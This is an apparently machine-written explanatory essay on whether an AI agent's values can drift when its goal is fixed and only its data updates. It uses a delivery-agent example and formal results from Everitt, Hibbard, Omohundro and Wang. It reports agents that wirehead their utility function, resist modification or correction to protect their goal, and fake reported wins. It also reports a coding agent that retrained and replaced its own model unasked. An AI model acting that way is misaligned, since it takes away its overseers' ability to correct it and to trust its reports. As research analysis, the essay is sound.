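# Can an AI System's Values Change When Its Goals Are Fixed and Only Its Data Can Be Updated?

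## What is fixed, what can change, and what counts as a change of values

Most AI systems that act over time have some parts that stay the same and others that change. For example, a route planner keeps its search procedure but revises its map, and a chat assistant keeps its trained network but accumulates notes about its user. The *fixed core* is the part that nothing updates while the system runs, such as its program code, a stated goal, a reward function or trained parameters. The *data layer* is everything the running system can update, including beliefs, learned estimates, notes and memory files. Designers commonly put the goal in the core because they want it to stay as they wrote it. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to keep the system pursuing what its designers intended.

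The division is ordinary textbook material. *Knowledge and Acting*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, describes an agent that starts with a store of knowledge and updates it from observation as it acts. The agent can receive goals before it starts, while it runs, or both. A delivery robot might have standing goals, such as keeping the laboratory clean and not damaging itself, and receive each delivery task while it runs. So some of the robot's goals can lie outside the core.

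A hypothetical delivery company uses an agent to plan its vans' routes. Every evening the agent generates candidate plans for the next day. Its code, which nobody changes after launch, calculates the expected number of satisfied customers for each plan and selects the plan with the highest number. The data layer stores who the customers are, where they live and when they are at home, along with learned estimates of how well various kinds of plan turn out and notes that the agent writes after each shift. The company could build this agent in at least three ways, each of which draws the line between core and data in a different place.

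### Three kinds of system

In a hand-built planner, a programmer writes a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome or history. The agent tries to make that number high. For the delivery agent, the number could be the share of customers who end the day satisfied. The agent also needs a world-model, a learned picture of what exists and what causes what, to predict the results of its plans.

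Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give a formal version. A history h is everything the agent has done and observed so far. A belief ρ gives the probability of each next observation, a utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and a policy π picks the next action. The value of taking action a after history h is

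Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γV(hae)]

where e is the next observation, E is the average over possible observations weighted by ρ, V is the value of carrying on from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early utility count for more than late. An optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q.

Everything such an agent learns enters through h. After three hundred days of deliveries, its predictions differ from those it made on the first day because h has grown, but ρ is still the same function. For this reason Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification, by which they mean an agent's changing its own future policy or utility function. Their example is Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps revising its record of which action works best in each situation. A single fixed rule from histories to actions accounts for every revision.

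A reinforcement learner has a reward function instead of a utility function. The reward function scores what happens, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the system. The delivery company might award one point for each customer who reports being satisfied. The system uses these points to learn to choose good plans, without anyone writing down how. Modern learners usually store what they have learned in a neural network. Each connection between two units in the network has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the other. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them little by little until the network behaves usefully.

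Many of these systems learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation or plan. For a task that pays out only at the end, the simplest update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

where s is a situation, s′ the one that followed it, and α a small step size. Suppose the agent rates "vans loaded by seven" at 0.50, the next situation turns out to be one it rates at 0.90, and α is 0.1. The first rating rises to 0.54. When the agent later chooses a plan, it consults these ratings. The reward function has shaped them but takes no direct part in the choice, so what steers the agent from moment to moment sits in the data layer, one step away from the rule that the designers fixed.

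Language-model agents also run on weights, but their developers have stopped adjusting them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, then make any later changes in separate releases. A model with frozen weights learns nothing from its conversations. It also keeps no internal state from one call to the next, which *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats as the root of the problem of identity in such agents. Continuity therefore has to come from text, such as persistent memory and instruction files. Persistent memory is text or data that the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one. An instruction file describes who the agent is and how it should behave, and the agent reads it at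 the start of every session.

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps and lets it act through them. The files listed in OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* include AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, a daily log, and MEMORY.md for selected long-term notes, which the agent should load only in its main private session. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent "This file is yours to evolve" and asks it to inform the user of any change. Northeastern University researchers who run several of these agents note in Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* that all of this is plain text, which the agent can read, edit and extend. Another product, Hermes, also uses a SOUL.md file and places its contents at the start of the text the model receives, according to Nous Research's *Use SOUL with Hermes*.

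Other designers keep part of this text out of the agent's reach. Ada, the agent in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and stores everything that persists outside the model's weights, but its software inserts the same identity sentence at every call. The delivery company faces the same choice. Its goal belongs to the core if the program gives the model the sentence about satisfied customers every evening and the agent cannot edit it, but the goal is data if the agent reads that sentence from a file it can edit, such as SOUL.md.

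| | Hand-built planner | Reinforcement learner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | Utility function, planning code | Reward function, learning rule | Frozen weights, surrounding program, any read-only instructions |
| Data layer | World-model, record of observations | Weights, including the value function | Memory files, notes, any editable instruction file |
| Where designers state the goal | In the code | In the reward function | In the instructions |

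Weights are therefore data in a reinforcement learner but part of the fixed core in a language-model agent. The difference is mainly one of timing. Developers use reinforcement learning to shape a language model's behaviour before release, and when training stops, any tendencies the weights have picked up become part of the core, whether or not anyone intended them.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) uses a finer division, with five layers: the original training, the later training for good behaviour, the agent's written self-description, its memory, and any changes it makes to its own weights. The layers differ in how fast they change, how easily people can reverse those changes, and how much an inspector can see. A reviewer can compare two versions of a self-description line by line, but may read every note in the agent's memory and still not know how strongly the notes will affect its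 next decision. Tallam combines these properties into a score for how hard each layer is to govern. The self-description scores 0.02 and memory scores 0.61, though the inputs are illustrative guesses, not measurements.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) reverses the division by identifying the agent with its lasting identity, memory and code, and treating the model as a replaceable part. Under that definition, a delivery company that switches to a newer model but keeps the notes still has the same agent, even though every weight is different.

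Weights do not have to stay frozen either. Most deployed agents keep their memory outside the weights for practical reasons given in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026): knowledge in the weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. But researchers are also working on agents whose weights change. The system in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) turns a session into questions and answers and trains a small set of add-on weights on them during the task. *ENGRAM* (2026) addresses when stored experience should be used for training and when the agent can then discard the records. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses work by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model adjusts its own weights, tested by having it repair a deliberately damaged version. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*,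 a coding agent on a routine maintenance job retrained and replaced the model that powered its own future instances, without being asked to. The weights of such an agent are once again part of the data layer, so arguments that depend on a frozen core no longer apply to it.

### Four meanings of "its values changed"

People use the phrase for at least four different events, and a system can undergo one without the others.

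The plainest is that someone or something rewrites the stated goal. Everitt and colleagues imagine a general-purpose agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The interface has a bug, and through it the agent submits a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Every outcome now scores perfectly and chess has stopped mattering. The delivery agent cannot do this while its goal is in code that it has no means of altering. A language-model agent with an editable instruction file can do it by saving a document, and its notes may come to work as instructions too, since OpenClaw directs the agent to record the user's preferences "as directives". (The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the general point, in a passage posted by Willison (2024), that in a language model the data affects the code.)

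A goal can also keep its wording while the words come to refer to something else, which is called representation drift. Suppose that at launch the delivery agent's world-model has one entry per person. After a year of learning, it has regrouped its records by account, because accounts predict orders better than people do. The line of code that counts satisfied customers has not changed, but it now counts accounts, so one buyer with six accounts carries more weight than five households with one account each.

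The system can also come to pursue a different goal in practice. During the delivery agent's first year, short routes satisfied customers because parcels arrived early, so the learned estimates that the code uses to score plans came to rate short routes highly. Now the company takes on a district where people are home only in the evening, and a longer, later route would satisfy more of them. The agent's notes record this correctly, but its estimates still rank short routes highest. "Keep routes short" now predicts the agent's choices better than "satisfy customers" does. Keeping routes short has become its effective goal, the goal that best describes what the system pursues, whatever its code contains. When a system acquires a new effective goal in this way, the change is motivation drift.

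Finally, the agent's behaviour may change only because it has learned a fact. Suppose that in the same district, the same notes do change the agent's estimates, so it drops the short morning route and sends the vans out at six in the evening. Its behaviour has changed sharply, but it is still choosing the plan with the most predicted satisfied customers, and it would have chosen the evening route on its first day had it known when people were home. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, h has grown and u has not changed. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) also allows that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals on new information. His argument that agents protect their goals covers only final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake.

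New information alone is therefore not a change of values. If it were, every system that learns would change its values with every observation, and the answer to whether a fixed goal can drift would be trivially yes. Behaviour is also a poor guide to whether values have changed. In the two versions of the evening district, the agent that altered its routes kept its goal, while the agent that carried on as before had lost it.

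The distinction depends on an assumption, which Bostrom traces to David Hume, that belief and motive are separate and that a belief doesn't move anyone to act without some desire. A hand-built planner satisfies this assumption because its beliefs and its utility function are separate objects that an engineer can inspect. A language-model agent lacks this separation because the model receives its notes about customers and its instructions about what to aim for as one stretch of text.

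Observing the agent's behaviour does not fully solve this problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal under some utility function if the agent cannot modify itself. The function can assign maximum utility when the latest action is the one the policy would have picked, and zero otherwise. By that construction, every agent has had a single goal all along, including the one that keeps choosing short routes. The notion of an effective goal is therefore useful only if the goal is simpler than a list of the agent's actions and predicts what the agent will do in situations not yet observed. Testing such predictions in practice means changing one part of the system, keeping the rest fixed and observing the result. Tallam did this on a small scale by restoring an agent's original self-description while leaving its accumulated memory in place, and the old behaviour only partly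 returned.

The hardest cases to classify involve derived goals, which a system adopts because it believes that reaching them serves another goal. "Keep routes short" began as one. It is just a belief about means until the agent would keep it even after learning that it no longer helps. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, disagreed about whether to expect this change. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, thought it wrong to assume that a system's initial goals will always dominate its decisions. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, an AI safety research group, agreed that derived goals would shift with experience but expected an advanced system to preserve its final goals.

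There are three views in this disagreement. Bostrom argues informally that an agent with a fixed final goal has reason to protect it, so learning changes only the means. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) supports this view with a proof about idealised agents. Wang holds that goals derived from experience can displace the goals the designers supplied. The third view is that a system trained with a fixed reward function learns to desire the things that accompanied reward in training, and that these desires guide what it does.

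## The view that an agent with a fixed goal will protect it

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will share certain tendencies, which he called drives, whatever their design, unless designers explicitly counteract them. One is a drive to preserve the utility function. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, explains that a change an agent makes to itself affects everything it does afterwards. Just as a faster algorithm would help the agent for the rest of its existence, a changed goal would do damage for that whole time, judged by its original goal. His example is a book-loving agent that takes up a malicious arsonist's suggestion, acquires the goal of burning books, and from then on works against what it used to want.

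An agent considering a new goal can only compare the futures with and without it by the goal it already has. If it adopted the new goal, its later actions would aim at something else and would probably serve its present goal less well, so it rejects the change. Bostrom calls this aim of preserving the present goal "goal-content integrity" and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival. A software agent that can copy itself need not care which copy keeps running, as long as some copy keeps working for the goal.

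The argument assumes that the agent has a definite goal to protect. Omohundro thinks that advanced systems will tend to acquire one even if their designers left the goal implicit in some complicated algorithm. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids such losses only if it acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An agent that can inspect and rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove its inconsistencies and write its goal down clearly. Bostrom is more cautious about a parallel argument about beliefs. An agent with incoherent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it doesn't expect to meet one, it has little reason to spend effort making its probabilities coherent.

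Both writers list exceptions, most of which arise because other parties can respond to an agent's goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that changes its utility function to value retaliation even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and reveals the change to deter rivals. Bostrom describes an agent that makes keeping its commitments a final goal because partners would not otherwise trust it. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement on Omohundro's website, adds that a very poor system might accept payment for modifying its goals to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would give up some of its goals to escape destruction. An agent may also delete part of a utility function that takes up a lot of storage if it never expects to use that part. Finally, an agent may have a goal about its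 own goals, such as wanting to become the kind of agent that acts from compassion.

In each of these cases, the change serves the agent's present goal. The claim is therefore that an agent of this kind will choose a new goal only if doing so serves its present one, not that its goals never change. People do not obviously behave like this. Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what those values are. For example, someone who does not much like children may decide to have a child, predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake.

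### Proofs about agents that can rewrite themselves

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it an ordinary problem-solving routine, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher that works from a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function. A typical utility function is

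u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

This is the expected sum of rewards r from the current step t to the end of the machine's life at T, given the machine's state s and the environment's state Env. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs that carrying them out now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a valid proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of searching further and finding a better rewrite later, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is also better than waiting.

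Suppose the delivery company's planner ran on such a machine, and one candidate rewrite replaced the count of satisfied customers with a constant score of 1,000. The axioms would still define utility by satisfied customers, so the machine would have to prove that it would satisfy more customers after it stopped counting them. No such proof exists if the axioms describe the situation correctly. The same rule blocks some good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber (2009) acknowledges in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that even a machine with unlimited computing power must therefore ignore improvements that it cannot prove. A real machine would miss more improvements because it has limited time to search for proofs.

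The Gödel machine keeps its goal because its designer wrote a checking rule into it. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proved that an optimal agent would leave its goal alone without such a rule. Each of his policies π looks at the history h and returns two things, an action a′ and the policy π′ that will take over at the next step. The value of a policy is

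v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

where γ is the discount for later utility and ha′ is the history with the new action added. The same u appears at every step, whichever policy is in charge by then. The optimal policy π* picks the action and successor with the highest value, and Hibbard's result is that it always picks itself as successor.

He proves this by contradiction. If handing over to another policy were strictly better after some history, that policy would have to do better than π* from there on for at least one possible next observation. But π* picks the best available combination of action and successor after every history, so no policy can do better.

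Hibbard assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement. He also explains why the result does not stop the agent from learning. An agent cannot use its existing predictions to judge whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate, so it learns to predict from what has already happened. It judges a new utility function by what it expects to happen. A Hibbard agent can therefore revise its whole model of the world and still have no reason to change its goal.

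### Three ways to score a change of goal

Everitt and colleagues found Hibbard's result weaker than it looks. Hibbard shows that an optimal agent may choose not to modify itself, but he relies on an assumption about strict improvement to settle every tie between modifying and not modifying. His result holds even for an agent that has no idea what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues argue that whether an agent modifies itself depends on exactly how it calculates the value of a modification.

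In their model, every action has two parts:

a = (ǎ, u′)

Here ǎ is what the agent does in the world, such as sending out a van, and u′ is the utility function it will use from the next step on. To leave itself unchanged, the agent selects the utility function it already has. In another version of the model, a new policy π′ takes the place of u′ and changes how the agent acts without changing its goal. The assumption that the agent can make any modification at any time is a deliberate overstatement of its powers. If an agent with that much freedom leaves its goal unchanged, so will an agent with fewer opportunities to change it, including one whose designers have locked the goal.

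Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value an action. Write h′ for the history after the action and the next observation, u for the present utility function, π for the present policy and π′ for the policy that will be in charge after the modification. Then

hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π)]

realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(h′) + γV(h′, π′)]

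The hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents score the whole future with their present one. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will make all later decisions, while the realistic agent expects the modified policy to make them.

The delivery agent shows what follows. Suppose that this evening it can either keep its goal or adopt one that scores 1,000 whatever happens, that it plans tomorrow's routes after making this choice, and that only tomorrow counts. If it keeps the goal, it will plan well and satisfy 10 customers. If it adopts the new goal, every plan will score the same, so nothing will favour a good one. Say that the vans stay in the depot and satisfy nobody. (Everitt and colleagues keep utilities between 0 and 1, but dividing every number by 1,000 would not change any choice.)

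| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of adopting the new goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | Adopts the new goal |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Keeps the goal |

The hedonistic agent gives the second option 1,000 because it scores that option using the new goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that returns the maximum for everything is always optimal for such an agent. After the switch, the agent may care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down.

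The ignorant agent correctly counts customers, but predicts 10 in both cases because it assumes that tomorrow's planner will be the one it has today. Everitt and colleagues prove that self-modification never affects the value such an agent calculates, so it may modify itself at any time or not at all. The agent does not seek a new goal, but it can still adopt one by accident. If adopting the new goal happened to bring in one extra satisfied customer tomorrow, the agent would predict 11 customers instead of 10 and adopt it.

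The realistic agent predicts that the vans will be idle and counts the customers they fail to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues prove that, at every step of the history this agent actually produces, its current policy does as well by the original utility function as its first policy would have done. If today's policy chooses optimally by the original goal, it will reject any successor that would act worse after even one possible observation, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability and the flaw therefore lowers the successor's value today. Tomorrow's policy is then optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each day after.

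Ties are now harmless. A realistic agent may still replace its code with a faster version that behaves the same way, or adopt a policy under which it would act badly in situations it will never reach. Designers need not write a penalty for self-modification into the goal.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic formula is the expected utility of the future as measured by the original goal. The contrast with ignorant and hedonistic agents is more informative, because designers could easily build either. An agent is typically ignorant if its designers assumed that its actions could never affect the agent itself. Reinforcement learning tends towards the hedonistic formula, and for a similar reason *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* leaves out agents whose only goal is to maximise reward, because they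 may "wirehead", or take control of the reward.

The theorem also assumes what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which means that changing its own goal does not directly affect the agent's utility and the world does not respond to the change. This assumption excludes most of the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list. Suppose a marketer offers the delivery agent a new goal, along with a one-off favour that would satisfy 12 customers tomorrow. If only tomorrow counts, the realistic agent compares 12 with the 10 it expects from keeping its goal, and accepts the offer. If every later day counts too, with γ at 0.9, keeping the goal is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which totals 100, so the marketer would have to offer more than 100. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore need a much larger offer, but the theorem does not guarantee that it would refuse one.

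A realistic agent also protects a goal that its designers got wrong. The Self-Aware Systems page describes a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals, because it would then play less chess. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as the main risk of realistic agents and give two further examples. If designers want the utility function to change as the agent learns what people value, a realistic agent may modify itself to stop learning, to protect its present goal. It may also remove any routine its designers added to make it try uncertain options to gain information, because each trial lowers the utility it expects.

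### Agents that are slightly imperfect

No real agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes the assumptions of Everitt and colleagues' model in four ways. An agent might optimise imperfectly, so that its choice at the start is worth up to ε less than the best one. It might instead optimise perfectly but have a utility function off by up to ε, beliefs whose probabilities are off by up to ε, or a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ*.

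They then ask how much value the agent can lose in the worst case, measured from some later step t without discounting the loss back to the start. With utilities between 0 and 1, an agent can get at most 1/(1 − γ) from any step onwards, or 10 when γ is 0.9. The last column below gives the values of the formulas for γ = 0.9 and small errors.

| What is imperfect | Worst-case loss | Example, as a share of the maximum |
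|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 1% at the start, 100% from step 45 |
| Utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 2% at every step |
| Beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: about 17% at every step |
| Discounting | roughly (2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂γ | γ* = 0.99: about 87% at every step |

Only the loss from imperfect optimisation grows, and it grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, and the agent may overlook anything worth less than ε at the start. It can therefore overlook a loss of up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. Once the agent has handed over to a worse policy, that policy makes the later decisions, and the definition doesn't require it to be nearly optimal. If each step is a day, a delivery agent with a 1% error at launch could become useless in about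 six weeks. With a higher γ of 0.99 and an error of the same proportion, this would take about fifteen months.

These figures are averages over everything that might happen, and in a particular case the collapse can come much sooner. Suppose the first observation has a 0.01 probability of being an unusual one, and the agent modifies itself to do everything wrong from then on if it sees that observation. It would then lose 9 of the 10 units of value, but the expected loss from the modification is only 0.09, less than the permitted error of 0.1. A perfect optimiser would refuse the modification because any possible flaw lowers the value of a successor, but a nearly perfect agent may accept it.

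Errors of knowledge behave differently because the agent still optimises perfectly according to its beliefs. It rejects every modification that looks worse to it, so its initial error does not compound. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous in such agents. The losses can still be large. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor γ of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99, and it must choose between one unit of utility a day for the first week and nothing afterwards, or nothing for the first week and one unit a day for ever. It values the first option at about 5.2 and the second at about 4.8, so it takes the first. At the correct discount factor, the values are about 7 and 93, so the agent loses most of what its designers wanted even though it has protected its goal.

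The exponential result is less worrying if designers really do care less about later years, because the total loss, valued from the start, then never exceeds ε. If they added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computing, later losses matter to them as much as early ones. Tětek and colleagues also stress that they calculated the worst case, and that an imperfect agent may do much better. An agent that knows it is imperfect might be more reluctant to modify itself, although its reasoning about this would be open to the same error.

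They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way, and they argue that their results support more research on making powerful systems correctable. Together with the results of Everitt and colleagues, theirs suggest that a nearly optimal agent may drift from its original goal by modifying itself, and so need correcting, yet still protect its current goal well enough to resist the people who try.

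### Changes that the agent does not choose

All of these arguments concern an agent that considers a change and accepts or rejects it. Everitt and colleagues say that they model only changes the agent makes to its own utility function, not changes made by others. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study environments that can read and write the agent's program. They find that in such environments a reward-seeking agent comes to resemble one whose sole purpose is survival. Hibbard rules these cases out by assuming that the environment has no such access. At the end of *Model-based Utility Functions*, he adds that an agent may make a mistake or fail to stop other agents from corrupting it. In his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) considers systems with limited resources that may come to violate their designers' intentions as they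 develop. Because he thinks it is difficult to prove that a system is ethical, he proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it.

An agent can also change its own goal without knowing it. The realistic agent in the theorem knows which of its actions modify it and what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues regard this assumption as unrealistic and would like to replace it with a general ability to learn such consequences. Until the delivery agent learns that installing a certain update will alter how it scores plans, it is in the same position as the ignorant agent for that update. Omohundro expects advanced systems to study themselves closely before changing anything for this reason, but having a reason to be careful does not mean they will know what a change will do.

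The goal may also stay the same while something it depends on changes. Everitt and colleagues point out that their chess agent, which would not rewrite its utility function, might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. Drift in the agent's representations can also change what the goal refers to.

Ordinary learning poses a further difficulty because the agents in these proofs calculate the value of every action directly from the utility function and their beliefs, while practical systems often rely on stored estimates. The delivery agent relied on such estimates, which changed slightly after each day's deliveries until it came to favour short routes. It did not face a choice on any evening between satisfying customers and keeping routes short, so it had nothing to reject.

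A defender of the view can reply that goal-content integrity covers this case too. An agent that foresaw its estimates diverging from its goal would have the same reason to prevent that as to refuse a new goal. It could correct the estimates by comparing them with its records of satisfied customers. But it would have to consider the comparison worthwhile, and if it judges that by the same estimates, it may decide that the evening is better spent finding shorter routes.

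## The view that goals derived from experience displace the given ones

Pei Wang would regard the delivery agent's drift towards short routes as normal. He expects any intelligent system to acquire goals that its designers did not give it, because of how he defines intelligence. *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification* (Wang, 2010) defines it as the ability to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited time and memory, may receive any kind of task at any moment, and has no guarantee that the future will resemble its past.

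This definition excludes most of the agents in the proofs about goal preservation, because those agents always find the best action. In his exchange with Muehlhauser, Wang says that AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, is not intelligent, and that conclusions about such agents do not apply to his own system.

That system is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. "Non-axiomatic" means that it can revise any of its beliefs about the world. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) divides it into a language, a logic, and a control mechanism that selects which inferences to carry out. Programmers build in the rules of all three, although the system may adjust some control settings as it runs. Its beliefs, desires and priorities change with experience.

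Goals in NARS are also data. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes original goals, which people give the system, from derivative goals, which the system produces from the original ones. NARS stores both in the same format. The 2020 design adds four built-in measures of the system's condition, including how busy it is and how far its desires are met, which work somewhat like innate goals. They compete with all other goals on equal terms, and none is a "supergoal". NARS therefore has a fixed way of reasoning but no fixed goal in its core. Reinforcement learning usually has a fixed goal, as Hammer (2022) notes in comparing a NARS-based system with Q-learning.

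### How NARS derives a goal

NARS attaches a truth-value to every belief. This is a pair of numbers, the frequency f and the confidence c:

f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part of it that supports the belief, and k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS plans the vans' routes and has used short routes on 100 days, 90 of which ended with satisfied customers. Its belief that short routes lead to satisfied customers has a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 100/101, or about 0.99. In NARS notation, this is ⟨0.90; 0.99⟩.

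A goal has a desire-value, which is also a pair of numbers. Wang defines the desire-value of an event as the truth-value of the statement that the event implies D, where D is the system's desired state, a summary of its current goals. Reasoning about goals then becomes ordinary reasoning. If short routes lead to satisfied customers, and satisfied customers lead to D, then short routes lead to D. The deduction formula gives the strength of the conclusion:

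f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) proposes this formula for derived goals because Wang's book on the logic does not specify one. If the company enters the goal of satisfied customers at ⟨1.00; 0.90⟩, the derived goal of keeping routes short receives ⟨0.90; 0.80⟩.

The system does not act on the new goal straight away, because an operation that serves one goal might ruin a more important one. Instead, the derived goal adjusts the desire-value of the event "routes are short", to which other goals may also have contributed. If saving fuel also called for short routes, for example, NARS would combine the evidence from both goals. It can do this only when the two desire-values come from separate inputs, since it would otherwise count some evidence twice.

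NARS then decides whether to pursue the event. It first reduces the desire-value to a single number, the expectation:

e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

For short routes this is 0.82. The decision rule also takes into account how plausible it is that the system can bring the event about. With d for the expected desirability, p for the expected plausibility, and t for a threshold above 0.5, the system pursues the event if

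p(d − 0.5) + 0.5 > t

A route planner can nearly always choose a short route, so p is close to 1. If the threshold is 0.7, the agent pursues short routes.

From then on, the derived goal no longer depends on its parent goal. NARS can continue to pursue it after achieving, abandoning or forgetting the parent, whereas a subroutine in a conventional program runs only as part of the routine that called it.

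An original goal can also lose influence without becoming less desirable. Each goal has a priority, which determines its share of processing time and decays over time. When memory is full, the system deletes the item with the lowest priority. If it derives the same goal twice, however, the priorities combine, so two priorities of 0.5 become 0.75. A goal the agent derives every evening can thus take processing time away from one the company entered once. In *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, Hahm, Xu and Wang (2022) suggest re-entering a goal periodically if it needs to last.

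### When the belief behind a goal becomes false

In its second year, the company takes on the district where people are home only in the evening. Short routes satisfy customers on only 30 of the next 300 days. Combined with its earlier evidence, this gives the agent 120 good days out of 400, so the truth-value of its belief about short routes falls to ⟨0.30; 0.998⟩. If the agent derived the goal of keeping routes short for the first time today, the expectation would be 0.45, too low to meet any permitted threshold.

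But the desire-value stored for short routes is still ⟨0.90; 0.80⟩, because revising a belief does not automatically revise the goals derived from it. The agent may derive the goal again from the revised belief. It cannot merge the new desire-value with the old one, since both depend on the same entry of the company's goal and on the same first 100 days, so it keeps both. Under Wang's 2010 specification, a system choosing between two truth-values for the same statement takes the one with the higher confidence. If the agent applied that rule here, it would choose the old value. Under the 2020 design it might choose differently, because that design does not select by confidence alone.

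If the company now enters its goal again, as Hahm and colleagues suggest, the second entry counts as a separate input, and the agent can combine it with only what it learned in the last 300 days. This hardly helps, because the expectation for short routes falls only from 0.82 to 0.81. The deduction formula multiplies confidence by frequency, so a well-supported belief that short routes nearly always fail becomes a very weak reason against them.

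NARS can keep following an old goal when a better plan is available. When two goals conflict, it follows the one with the higher desire-value. Suppose the company tried late routes with some of its vans over the same 300 days and satisfied customers on 240 of those days. The goal of driving late would have an expectation of only 0.72, so the agent would keep to short routes, even though they now work only one day in ten. Late routes would have to succeed more often to displace short ones. At a success rate of 95%, their expectation would be 0.88.

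Xu's paper contains a possible remedy, although he developed it for a different problem. NARS programmers have usually expressed "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". Xu imagines a button that usually does no harm but often hurts the system when a light is on. Because pressing the button is usually followed by no hurt, the system derives the goal of pressing it, and may do so even when the light is on. The derived goal works against its parent goal from the start, without any belief having to become false first.

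Xu therefore adds anti-goals, which are events to avoid. If short routes lead to complaints, and complaints are an anti-goal, then short routes become an anti-goal too. Suppose the company had entered complaints as an anti-goal, and short routes had led to complaints on 270 of the last 300 days. That record would count as heavily against short routes as the first year's success counts for them, and the agent would stop pursuing short routes.

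| How the agent calculates the desire-value of short routes | Desire-value | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| From the first 100 days | ⟨0.90; 0.80⟩ | 0.82 |
| Afresh, from all 400 days | ⟨0.30; 0.27⟩ | 0.45 |
| First-year value merged with the last 300 days, after the company enters its goal again | ⟨0.88; 0.81⟩ | 0.81 |
| First-year value merged with the last 300 days, with complaints as an anti-goal | ⟨0.49; 0.89⟩ | 0.49 |

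Xu tested anti-goals in a minimal system with a light, a button, and either food to obtain or hurt to avoid. The system derived the right goal or anti-goal in all four cases. Each run lasted only 160 cycles and had a single given goal, so the test does not show whether derived goals outlast the goals they came from in a system that runs for years.

### Goal alienation

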